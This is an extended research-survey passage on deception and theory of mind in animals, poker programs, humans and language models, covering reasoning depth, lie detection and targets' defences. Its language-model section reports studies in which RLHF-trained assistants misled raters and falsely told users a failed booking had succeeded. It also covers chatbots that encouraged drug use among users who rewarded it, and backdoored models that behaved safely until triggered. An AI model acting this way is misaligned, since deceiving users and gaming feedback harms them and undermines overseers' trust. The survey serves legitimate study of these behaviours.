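The raven peephole experiment is good evidence against the simplest behaviour rules, but it isn't conclusive. The ravens didn't reliably hide food where someone at the peephole couldn't see it. On average they made 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also tested responses to what a competitor can see, not to what it falsely believes. Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees probably don't understand false beliefs, although Krupenye and colleagues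 reported in 2016 that great apes anticipate actions based on them. Dogs failed a test of whether they would use their own experience of unfamiliar barriers to judge what others could see. Emery and Clayton (2016) welcomed the raven study in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, but found little consensus on whether any animal other than humans has a theory of mind, after some 40 years of research.

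### Poker programs

A poker program's designers can say what it calculates when it decides whether to bluff. In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned its basic strategy by playing against itself. In this kind of training, the program calculates how much more each alternative action would have earned, keeps a running total for each action, and chooses the actions with higher totals more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

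In the simplified hand from earlier sections, this method would lead the program to bluff with about half of its weak hands. It would learn to bluff from the running totals alone, without anyone telling it that people can have false beliefs.

When the professionals used bets that Libratus's basic strategy covered poorly, the program calculated better replies overnight. This let it adapt during the match without studying its opponents' minds. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, did not adjust to its opponents' habits.

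These programs undermine the claim that deception can last only if the deceiver has a model of the particular target. As in the simplified hand, an opponent who learns exactly how often an equilibrium bluffer bluffs can't profit from knowing it. However, the program wins less from weak players than it could by exploiting their habits.

The programs do represent something close to a belief, however. Before Pluribus acts, it calculates how it would play every hand it might hold, so that its bet doesn't give away the hand it has. In effect, it models what an ideal, well-informed observer could conclude from the bet, but not what its actual opponents have concluded.

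### Models that learn from approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a sample of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model predicts people will judge better. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, this process can make the language model produce more answers of that kind.

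*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human raters, who had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a computer program. After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but raters approved more of them, including more of the wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
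|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

The model could have produced the result for programs without representing what a rater would think. Raters usually checked a program by writing a few simple tests. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in a standard set, so it learned to write programs that passed simple tests, whether or not they worked in general. Many of its faulty programs then passed the raters' tests too.

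The question-answering results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model had never seen the passages the questions were about. The language model had seen only short extracts, too short to work out the answer to about 87 per cent of the questions. Training could therefore reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they ran only small checks on the programming task. They also accept that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Their results suggest that whether the model does mislead depends on whether telling the truth would be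 rewarded as highly.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied models that learn directly from their users' ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of booking instead, much as the drongos switched tricks when one stopped working.

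In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only 2 per cent of these users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify this 2 per cent from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This looks more like modelling the target, but the chatbot may only have learned to link certain descriptions with certain answers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it. Training on such ratings can therefore only teach a model to exploit weaknesses common among raters.

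A model may also adapt a trick it learned in training more slowly than a drongo adapts its call. A drongo can change its call at the next attempt, but if users began to check their bookings, the assistant might keep lying until further training changed its behaviour.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a flawed measure of success from responding to the evaluation process, for example by behaving well only when there are signs of training. But even a system that responds to evaluation may have no model of the evaluator's beliefs. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers built systems that behaved safely until a particular trigger appeared, which requires only a fixed reaction to the trigger. This behaviour survived safety training.

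### Changing only what the target knows

An experimenter can test whether a deceiver has a model of the target by changing only what the target knows. A deceiver with such a model should change tactics before the target's behavior changes. For example, the experimenter could repeatedly play a starling's alarm to a babbler through a loudspeaker while a drongo watches. A drongo that follows win-stay, lose-shift would still use the starling alarm if it had worked last time, whereas one that keeps track of what the babbler has heard would choose another call.

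An equilibrium poker program would fail this test. It bluffs at the same rate whether Alice has studied its play for years or has just learned the rules. It still deceives people, so the test can detect a model of the target but can't show whether an agent can deceive.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) gave language models a version of this test. The model plays a team game in which it sees people move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room. The experimenter then asks one player what a container holds, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can give up half a point to tell someone something, true or false. Suppose the model sees someone replace an apple in a bag with a ball, and the experimenter is about to ask an opponent what is in the bag.

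| When the opponent leaves the room | What the opponent believes | The model's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the swap | The bag holds a ball, which is true | Lie |
| Just before the swap | The bag holds an apple, which is false | Say nothing |

The lie is worth half a point in the first case if the opponent believes it, but it would waste half a point in the second because the opponent is already wrong.

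Ackerman tested 28 models and found that those that could write out their reasoning first were much better at limiting their lies to cases where lying helped. A group of capable models that had to act without doing this made the right choice about 15 per cent of the time, and 29 per cent when Ackerman listed what each player believed. Yet most of these models could almost always state a teammate's false belief. An agent can thus know what someone believes without using that knowledge to deceive.

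A model may also fail because it is reluctant to lie. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman suggests this may be because the developers tried to shape the models' character.

Passing the test is not conclusive either, because a rule such as "lie if the opponent left after the last change" would give the right answer in both rows of the table. Ackerman found some evidence against such simple rules in related tasks, where the model had to decide whether a teammate needed information. Among the models that acted at once and did well, accuracy fell when the players' beliefs changed more often, but it did not consistently fall when the story contained more irrelevant events. This suggests the models were keeping track of beliefs, though Ackerman can't rule out that their lies imitated stories in their training data.

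Andrew Whiten proposed a stricter standard, which Bugnyar and colleagues apply to their ravens. By this standard, an animal represents a mental state if it treats many different causes and effects as having something in common. Suppose the opponent could learn of the swap in five ways, such as seeing it in a mirror or hearing about it from a friend, and the deceiver has four possible responses. Separate rules linking each cause to each response would require 5 × 4 = 20 links. A deceiver that keeps track of whether the opponent knows needs only 5 + 4 = 9. If it also responds correctly to combinations it has never met, a collection of separate rules becomes a much less likely explanation. The peephole gave the ravens one such new combination.

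A model's written reasoning might be easier to examine, but Williams and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They found that their chatbot's reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user. In one of Ackerman's examples, by contrast, a GPT-5 model reasoned that an opponent knew about an apple in a bag but might believe a lie, then told the opponent that the bag held a brick.

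In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied what the persuader knew about the target. The persuader had to get the target to choose one of three policies by revealing true facts about the policies. Two particular facts would lead the target to choose that policy, but if it learned everything it would choose a different one, so the persuader had to leave some facts out. The target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but never volunteered information. Choosing facts at random would succeed at most about 10 per cent of the time.

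| Persuader | Success when told what the target knows and wants | Success when it has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

When they had to find out what was in the target's mind, people asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 could use a description of the target's mind but didn't work one out for itself, though they say it may instead have struggled to plan several steps ahead.

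When the targets were people instead of a program, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, and the difference was clear when o3 was shown what the target knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues attribute some of its success to rhetoric and to the targets' willingness to cooperate.

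## How deeply people and machines reason, and whether another step pays

If most targets stop reasoning after a step or two, a deceiver needs little depth to reason further than they do and little computation to simulate them. Experimenters can't observe a person's depth directly and have to infer it from choices, so they look for games in which each further step leads to a different choice.

### Depth in games without messages

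In the guessing game, players at each depth of reasoning name a different number. When Nagel ran it with groups of 15 to 18 people and a target of two-thirds of the average, the first guesses averaged about 37, with a median of 33. Many were close to 33 or 22, the guesses at depths 1 and 2, and hardly anyone began near the equilibrium of zero. With an average of 37, the best guess would have been about 24.

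| Depth | Guess | Distance from the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 9 |
| 2 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24 |

The second step of reasoning helped, but a third would have cancelled the gain. Guesses fell when the same people played again, so more steps would have helped in later games.

Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games. At that average, their model puts 22 per cent of players at depth 0, 33 per cent at depth 1, 25 per cent at depth 2, 13 per cent at depth 3 and 7 per cent deeper. The level-k model accounts for the clusters in Nagel's data, while the cognitive hierarchy model also explains why equilibrium predicts behaviour well in some games and badly in others. *Cognitive Hierarchy* applies the model to games that people play once and to the first round of repeated games, so the figure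 of 1.5 describes people who are new to a game. Experience or training can lead them to reason more deeply.

Two other studies tested the assumptions behind such estimates. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, asked people to predict how others had played. People often expected a few naive players and some who responded to the naive ones, which supports the idea that they imagine a mixture of depths. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012) compared four models on nine sets of data. The most accurate model assumed that players reason to a limited depth and usually, but not always, choose the better option. Because players can make mistakes, a single choice is weak evidence of how deeply someone reasons.

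The betting game that Brocas and colleagues studied provides another measure of how deeply people reason. A player at depth 1 treats the other player's decision as random, and the deeper types build on depth 1.

| Depth | The first player bets | The second player bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | When she knows the state is B or C |
| 2 | Only when he knows the state is C | When she knows the state is B or C |
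| 3 | Only when he knows the state is C | Never |

Crawford reports that the experiment found a cluster of players at each of these depths, and another whose choices looked irrational.

Whether the second player gains from the third step depends on which first players she meets. If she never bets, she always gets 10. If every first player is at depth 1, betting in B and C earns her 15 on average, because she sometimes wins 30. If they are all at depth 2, they bet only in C, where she gets 5, and her average falls to 8.3. Refusing every bet is better only if fewer than a quarter of first players are at depth 1.

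### Following a story

People seem to reason much more deeply when they read. Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall (1998) read students short stories and asked about nested beliefs, such as what Bob thinks Alice wants him to believe. The students did well up to the fourth level but often failed at the fifth.

Following a story is easier than playing poker because the storyteller has already decided what each character believes, and the reader only has to keep track of it. A poker player also has to calculate how often her opponent would bluff if he expected her to fold, and then how she should respond.

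Liu and Ziegler point out that a player may also stop reasoning early because she thinks the other players don't reason deeply. Her choice in the guessing game therefore sets only a lower limit on how deeply she can reason.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by replacing the other players with computers that reason perfectly, and telling people so. In a version of the barbecue puzzle designed to remove doubts about the other players, people managed two to three steps on average. This is more than 1.5, so doubts about others explain some of the gap, but it is still fewer steps than people can follow in a story.

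A test of nested stories can show that a target can understand a double bluff without showing that she will think of one when it matters.

### How far people exaggerate, and how far others believe them

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, measured depth of reasoning in a deception game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent a message naming a number in that range. The receiver then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender wanted the choice to exceed it by a bias of 0, 1 or 2. Both players knew the bias. In the main version, 36 students at the California Institute of Technology played 45 rounds, changing partners after each round.

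When the bias is 1, a sender who expects the receiver to believe him adds 1 to the number. A sender who expects the receiver to subtract 1 adds 2, and so on, although nobody can report a number above 5. Wang and colleagues count a sender's exaggeration and the receiver's correction as a single level, so each of their levels covers two depths on the scale used here.

| What the sender expects | Depth | Messages for secret numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Senders of this type |
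|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; he tells the truth | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| The receiver will believe him | 1 or 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 4 |
| The receiver will correct for one exaggeration | 3 or 4 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3 |
| The receiver will correct for two | 5 or more | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 |

Another four senders came closest to the best possible reply to the receivers' actual behaviour, and one fitted no type. These senders seem to reason more deeply than Nagel's players, but they were students at a highly selective university and had 45 rounds to practise. In a second version, where the same two people played together throughout, seven of the 12 senders told the truth or exaggerated only once.

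In equilibrium, when the bias is 2, the message is unrelated to the secret number and the receiver always chooses 3. The observed correlation between the secret number and the message was 0.34, so the messages were partly informative. The message was more strongly correlated with the receiver's choice, at 0.58.

This trust did not benefit them. They earned an average of 80.6 points a round, about what they would have earned by always choosing 3. A receiver who knew how senders behaved would have chosen 3 after hearing "5" and 2 after anything lower. She could have learned this rule from a record of past rounds, without reasoning about anyone's mind.

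The senders did not clearly gain either. With a bias of 2, they averaged 43 points, but they would have earned about 49 if receivers had ignored them and always chosen 3. Chance may account for some of this difference. If every sender had told the truth and every receiver had believed it, senders would have earned 57 and receivers 110. But each sender could then have earned more by exaggerating, so honesty would not have lasted.

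An individual sender did gain from reasoning one more step. Against the actual receivers, the best policy was to add 2 to the true number when the bias was 1, and to say "5" every time when the bias was 2. Both are the best replies to a receiver who corrects for one exaggeration. Senders who told the truth or exaggerated only once earned less than they could have.

Wang and colleagues also recorded where ten of the senders looked on a screen that showed the payoffs for every secret number and every choice. Senders looked at the row for the true number about five times as long as at any other row, and over 40 per cent longer at their own payoffs than at the receiver's. This suggests that they simulated the receiver only partly, since the receiver didn't know the true number and would have had to consider all five. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the screen did not state the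 bias, and senders could easily find it by comparing payoffs in the true row.

Among six senders the researchers had classed as exaggerating once or allowing for one correction, five looked most at the payoffs that their type would need to consider. This supports the classification, though the sample is very small. Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect mental effort or guilt. Effort seems more likely to explain at least some of the widening, because senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies.

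When the bias was 2, a statistical rule based on the message and the sender's gaze got the secret number wrong 38 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the actual receivers. Using the rule would have raised the receivers' average from 81 points to 98. Senders who knew that receivers were using their gaze this way could try to look elsewhere.

### Whether liars and lie detectors consider each other

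Someone may avoid big lies because they are considering what others will believe, or simply because they dislike telling such lies. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, created a game to distinguish these explanations. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. If the receiver accepts the report, the sender gets a point for each marble reported as red and the receiver gets a point for each of the rest. If the receiver rejects a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, both players score as if it had been accepted, but the receiver also loses 5 points.

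In the first experiment, 212 students alternated between the two roles. They thought their opponent was another person, but it was a computer, and they got no feedback on individual rounds. They lied more often when the truth was worse for them, and they claimed more red marbles when the box contained more. Someone with a fixed distaste for large lies would not have adjusted their lies to the contents of the box.

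Receivers were also more likely to reject reports that were improbable or that favoured the sender. Oey and colleagues conclude that they considered the sender's aims, but the payoffs offer a simpler explanation. If the sender reports k red marbles and the receiver thinks the chance of a lie is q, rejecting pays only if

5q + (1 − q)(5 − k) > 10 − k, or q > 5/k.

A receiver who thought that 70 per cent of reports were lies, whatever number they gave, should therefore accept a report of 7 and reject a report of 8. She would treat high numbers with more suspicion because they cost her more, without considering what the sender wanted.

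A second experiment, with 258 students, gives stronger evidence about senders. The receiver saw only part of the box through a window, while the sender saw all of it and knew what the receiver could see. For example, the whole box might be 20 per cent red when the visible part was 80 per cent red. Senders' lies should depend on the whole box if they judge a lie by what they find likely themselves, and on the visible part if they judge it by what the receiver will find likely.

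Senders adjusted their lies to what the receiver saw in the window. This explained about 12 per cent of the variation in the size of lies, while what the sender alone knew explained 0.3 per cent. Senders also lied more often when the window made high numbers look plausible. But they took the receiver's view imperfectly, since their estimates of what the receiver believed were skewed towards what they knew themselves.

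Oey and colleagues conclude that both players reason to at least depth 2, but their data don't rule out deeper reasoning. The results are also averages over many people, some of whom may not have considered the receiver at all. Switching roles every round may have encouraged players to think about the other player more than a liar normally would.

### Language models

Language models show a similar gap between following nested beliefs and using them. *LLMs Achieve Adult Human Performance on Higher-Order Theory of Mind Tasks* (Street et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) answered questions about sixth-order beliefs better than adults did. Yet many of the models in Ackerman's 2026 team game could state what a teammate believed but still lied at the wrong times.

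In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared 22 language models on games that economists also use to study people. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, all trained to reason at length before answering, did best in most games. Size alone did not determine performance, and asking a model to reason step by step helped some models much more than others.

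A model's guess in Nagel's game is hard to interpret because textbooks and articles discuss the game at length. A model that answers "zero" may have worked through the argument or may be recalling it. An unfamiliar version would help distinguish the two. For example, if players choose from 100 to 200 and aim for 1.3 times the average, the equilibrium is 200. Zero can also be a poor guess in the original game, because 22 would have come much closer to the target against Nagel's players.

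In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2024), Thilo Hagendorff used stories to test double bluffs. In the simple stories, a model could mislead someone by recommending the wrong place, and GPT-4 did so 99 per cent of the time. In the harder stories, the other person expected a trick, so the model had to allow for that suspicion. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer 71 per cent of the time in these stories when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

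That result depends on the prompt as well as the model. The stories also resemble standard psychological tests that appear in training data, and they include the fact that the other person is suspicious. A deceiver usually has to find that out, and o3 rarely did in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game. These results are for models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But a test that supplies the target's state of mind will overstate what any of them would do unaided.

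### Simulations in which depth helps

Measuring people and models shows how deeply they reason about other minds, but not whether reasoning more deeply would improve their results. Computer simulations can test this because the programmer sets each player's depth of reasoning. In *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?*, Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij (2013) simulated such players in four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors.

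Suppose Alice has mostly played rock. At depth 1, Bob expects rock and plays paper. At depth 2, Alice expects Bob to respond to her record with paper, so she plays scissors. At depth 3, Bob expects scissors and plays rock. At depth 4, Alice expects rock and plays paper.

De Weerd and colleagues found that players with first- and second-order theory of mind (depths 2 and 3) clearly beat shallower opponents. A fourth step added much less. The players could fall back on a shallower prediction when the deeper one kept failing, so extra depth did not commit them to a wrong view of the opponent.

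The gains from each further step of reasoning may shrink partly because errors accumulate. If each prediction in a chain has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that every prediction is right is 51 per cent for three steps and 33 per cent for five, about the same as the chance of guessing an opponent's move at random in rock-paper-scissors.

How much another step of reasoning helps depends on the game. In *Negotiating with Other Minds* (2017), the same researchers simulated traders who knew their own goals but not each other's. Reasoning at depth 2 helped only a little, while depth 3 helped greatly, because a trader at depth 3 could choose offers that revealed its own goals to its partner. People who negotiated with the simulated traders tended to reason at depth 3 when their partner did.

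Depth also earns nothing against an opponent who plays an equilibrium, such as Alice when she calls half of Bob's bets at random.

### When a deep reasoner meets a simple partner

Reasoning more deeply about other people can make your conclusions worse. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give the example of waving to a friend who doesn't wave back. The friend probably didn't see you. With more steps of reasoning, you might conclude that he saw you and ignored you, or even that he came down that street to ignore you.

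They simulated this kind of mistake in the 12-round bargaining game in which a depth-2 sender passes for a random one, this time with some receivers at depth 3. The extra depth helped against the depth-2 sender. The depth-3 receiver saw through his act and pretended to be hard to please by rejecting low offers. A stingy sender then offered more. He still earned more than she did, but by a smaller margin.

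When the sender really was random, the depth-3 receiver took about five rounds to recognise him, while a depth-1 receiver took about two. The depth-3 receiver was slower because she knew that a deceiver might make offers that looked random. The delay reduced her payoff only slightly, since the best response to a random sender is to accept any reasonable offer.

The depth-3 receiver lost more against the simplest self-interested sender, who is at depth 0. He lowers his offer when she accepts and raises it when she refuses. A depth-1 receiver keeps refusing until he offers a good share. But the depth-3 receiver expects a self-interested sender to be at depth 2 and to open generously to disguise himself. The depth-0 sender opens with almost nothing, so she decides he must be random and accepts his low offers.

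Suppose he offers nothing at first, adds a tenth after each refusal up to a half, and never lowers his offer. A receiver who refuses the first five offers then gets a half in each of the remaining seven rounds, or 3.5 in total. One who refuses only the first offer gets a tenth in each of 11 rounds, or 1.1 in total. The second receiver also never learns of her mistake, because only a refusal would have shown her that he responds to refusals.

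Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may involve too much strategic reasoning about innocent behaviour, whereas many earlier accounts treat it as a failure of theory of mind. Their simulations show that this is possible but don't test it, since no patients took part. In the simulations, random behaviour alone did not create suspicion. When they made all the self-interested senders much more erratic, the depth-3 receiver took a random sender for a muddled but harmless one.

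Her mistake comes from the type of sender she leaves out, not from the number of steps she takes. She allows for a random sender and for one exactly one step below her, but not for the simple bargainer she faces. A receiver of the same depth who allowed for every shallower type, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, could have recognised him. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon accepts this remedy but warns that it still takes a lot of computation, and proposes agents that adjust their depth to the partner and the situation. De Weerd's players did something similar, which may be why reasoning more deeply rarely hurt them.

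### A measurement that could separate the views

The experiments suggest that equilibrium predicts new players' behaviour poorly, but they partly support using it to predict the direction in which behaviour changes. In Wang and colleagues' game, messages became less informative as the players' interests moved apart, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. Players also moved slightly towards equilibrium over the 45 rounds. The view that nobody can systematically fool a rational target may therefore describe experienced targets better than beginners.

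On average, the evidence supports the view that reasoning one step further than the target is enough, since most people stop early and the best senders were one step ahead of typical receivers. But the senders ranged from depth 0 to depth 5 or more, and if targets vary as much, a deceiver who knows the average still knows little about how deeply a particular target reasons.

Targets who reason shallowly are easy to simulate, which favors the simulation view. But the eye-tracking suggests that people simulate them badly, and Wang's receivers would have done better by using a few statistics about past messages than they did by reasoning. The senders in Oey's game who followed the window had no feedback from which to learn the habit, so their behavior is harder to explain without some model of the target.

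None of these games tests the effect of unawareness, because the experimenters explained every possible move to both players. A target who reasons to depth 4 in a laboratory could still buy the flooded car because the possibility of flood damage never occurred to them.

An experimenter cannot tell from choices alone which method a deceiver is using, because different methods often lead to the same lie. It would help to ask deceivers before each message how likely the target is to believe it, and to pay them for accurate estimates. The experimenter could then change one thing at a time over many rounds with the same target.

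| Change | Deceiver who relies on typical depth | Deceiver who simulates this target | Deceiver who relies on past success |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sees the target catch someone else in the same lie | Keeps his prediction | Changes it at once | Changes it only after his own lie fails |
| He learns that most people in her position are suspicious | Changes it at once | Changes it little if he knows her well | Keeps it until his own lies fail |

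Comparing these predictions with what the deceivers earned would also show whether a better model of the target is worth the effort. Wang and colleagues tracked only the senders' eyes, and Oey and colleagues used a computer as the opponent, so neither experiment measured how well a deceiver's expectations matched the target's reasoning.

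## Whether a shallower target can protect itself

Most people stop after a step or two of reasoning about other minds, so a deceiver can often reason further than the target can represent. But the target may still notice that something is wrong, or act in a way that leaves the deceiver less to gain.

### An alarm for behaviour that fits no known type

A parasite that looks like an ant can get past an ant colony's guards, but it gives itself away by eating instead of working. Alon and colleagues use this example to introduce a defence for targets who can't work out what a deceiver is doing. The target checks whether the other player behaves like any type she can model. If no type fits, she stops relying on her beliefs and protects herself.

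They tested the defence in the 12-round bargaining game, where Bob, at depth 2, passes for a sender who makes random offers. Alice, at depth 1, can't detect this with Bayes' rule alone, so she also checks whether Bob's offers resemble the sequences that each type of sender usually produces.

For each type, Alice simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses each one with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. A random sender makes seven or eight different offers in 12 rounds on average, so a sender who keeps repeating the same low offer stands out. She rules out a type if Bob's sequence shrinks much more or much less than that type's simulated sequences.

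She also checks her total winnings against what each type would have given her. If she accepts every offer from a random sender, she should win 6 on average over the 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If Bob offers 0.6 once and 0.1 from then on, she wins only 1.7. How much variation she should tolerate is less obvious.

| Share of simulated totals she treats as too low, and as too high | Totals she accepts | Chance that a truly random sender's total falls outside |
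|---|---|---|
| 10% each | About 4.6 to 7.4 | 20% |
| 30% each | About 5.4 to 6.6 | 60% |

Alice repeats both checks after every round. Once she rules out a type, she never reconsiders it, because she assumes that nobody changes type during a game. This makes false alarms more likely than the table suggests.

When she has ruled out every type, she refuses all further offers. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. It leaves both players with nothing for the rest of the game, so Bob has a reason to avoid setting it off.

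### Deterrence and false alarms

Alon and colleagues tried five settings for each check, which made 25 combinations. They report running each one 50 times, although a figure caption gives 20. The deceiver knew how the alarm worked and could simulate it.

| Sender | Receiver's average per round without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at loose settings, and close to nothing at strict ones |
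| Deceiver who wants to keep at least 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, and about 0.2 at the best |
| Deceiver who wants to keep at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1 unless both checks are at 10% |

The alarm forced the less greedy deceiver to vary its offers and give away more, though it still pretended to be random. It stayed just inside the limits until this no longer benefited it, then let the alarm go off. At one pair of settings, this happened after six rounds. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

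The greedier deceiver couldn't profit from offers generous enough to avoid the alarm. It usually set off the alarm early, and both players lost. In one illustrated case, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. That ratio can be misleading, because it can fall even while the receiver becomes poorer.

False alarms were common. The chance of wrongly rejecting a random sender stayed below one-half with both checks at their loosest, but approached certainty at strict settings. If the alarm loses Alice 0.1 a round against random senders and gains her 0.1 against deceivers, it helps her overall only if she meets more deceivers than random senders. Even this overstates the alarm's value, because no single setting was best against every sender. She also can't tune the alarm by simulating deceivers, because she has no model of them.

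The threat deters Bob only because he can predict Alice's response. It would not deter a deceiver with no model of the target, such as the cuckoo, although a target who raised the alarm could still prevent further losses. Alice must also be willing to carry out the threat. A computer program can be written to refuse, but a person may give in when the next offer arrives.

The alarm can also go off by mistake, because the partner is unexpectedly generous, makes a careless error or is shallower than Alice assumed. It can also fail to go off before a patient deceiver betrays her in the last round. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm could help explain paranoia, even in people who don't reason too deeply about others.

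### A safe move in a game of opposed interests

In some games, the target can't refuse to deal. When the game is zero-sum, Alon and colleagues' target switches to minimax, which guards against the worst the opponent could do. They tested this in a game where one of two payoff tables is chosen at random and, in the version described here, only Bob knows which. Bob chooses a row while Alice chooses a column, and she pays him the amount in that cell.

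| Payoff table and Bob's row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

At depth 0, Bob picks the row with the better average, which is top in the first table and bottom in the second. Alice, at depth 1, can therefore tell which table applies and choose the column that gives him nothing. At depth 2, Bob exploits this by opening with bottom when the first table applies. Alice then believes the second table applies and chooses left, which gives him 4.

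If Alice is at depth 3, she sees through Bob's deception and chooses right, so Bob loses 2 whenever he plays bottom. He can't model such an opponent, so without the alarm he mistakes her choices for random errors and keeps losing. With the alarm, he notices that her choices fit no type he knows and switches to top, the row whose worst result is zero. Her best reply is middle, which also gives zero. The alarm thus protects a would-be deceiver from a deeper target by making him play as an honest player would.

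Alice would be harder to protect in Bob's place, because she doesn't know which table applies. If she stops drawing conclusions from his play, no column or mixture of columns guarantees her an average loss of less than 2 a round. Minimax is a good defence only when the target knows enough about the payoffs to find a safe move, and the deceiver may be hiding that information.

### Ignoring what the deceiver does

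A target can also decide in advance not to let the deceiver influence her beliefs. Alice loses nothing by doing this in the two-box game, where Bob's messages are useless, but a target who ignores partly honest messages loses valuable information. For example, babblers that ignored every drongo would miss real warnings of predators.

In the bargaining game, Alice has to respond to the offers, but she can ignore what they suggest about the sender. Suppose she accepts every offer of at least 0.4 and refuses all others. A random sender then gives her an average of 0.445 a round, compared with 0.5 if she accepted everything. If either deceiver knows her rule, his best policy is to offer 0.4 every time, since even the greedier one would keep 0.6. In theory, this rule does better than the alarm against all three senders in the earlier table.

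The rule has weaknesses too. If the sender insisted on keeping at least 0.7, he would never offer 0.4, and she would get nothing when she could have had up to 0.3. She also has to stick to the rule in the final round, when refusing 0.3 gains her nothing. So she needs a rough idea of what senders will accept and a reputation for keeping to her rule.

To ignore a message, the target must also recognise it as one, and the buyer of the flooded car can't recognise the seller's silence as a message.

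### Acting unpredictably

In poker, Alice could protect herself by calling at random, even against an opponent with a perfect model of her. Unpredictability can also help a target outside card games, but it may have serious drawbacks.

Noor and Payró (2026), in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, study a target that gives something up by being careful. A prey animal listens to a forest that is either safe or contains a predator. In each period the forest is noisy or silent. The predator can step towards the prey unnoticed during natural noise, but a step during silence makes a noise of its own. The more steps the predator has taken, the better its chance of catching a relaxed prey.

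A vigilant prey can't be caught, but vigilance is tiring. Suppose a period of vigilance is worth 0.8 to her, a relaxed period is worth 1 if she isn't caught, and being caught is worth nothing. She should relax as long as

chance of a predator × chance that it attacks × chance that the attack succeeds ≤ 0.2.

In one class of equilibria, the prey relaxes completely until she has heard a certain number of noises. After that she is vigilant at random, more often after a noise and less often after a silence. The predator can't see whether she is vigilant when it decides to attack, but if she followed a fixed schedule, it could attack when she wasn't vigilant.

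When she randomises, she expects the same payoff from relaxing as from staying vigilant. As in poker, she benefits from how her unpredictability affects the other player. Even in a safe forest, each vigilant period lowers her payoff by 0.2.

This prey has correct beliefs about the predator's strategy, so she is not a shallow reasoner. The model therefore shows why a protected target might be unpredictable, but not how a shallow target would find the right frequency.

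### Looking for traces of concealment

The predator can wait for natural noise to cover each step, so that the forest sounds the same as a safe one. Noor and Payró call this a Moriarty strategy if the predator also waits indefinitely before attacking. To move faster, the predator has to add noise, which can leave a pattern.

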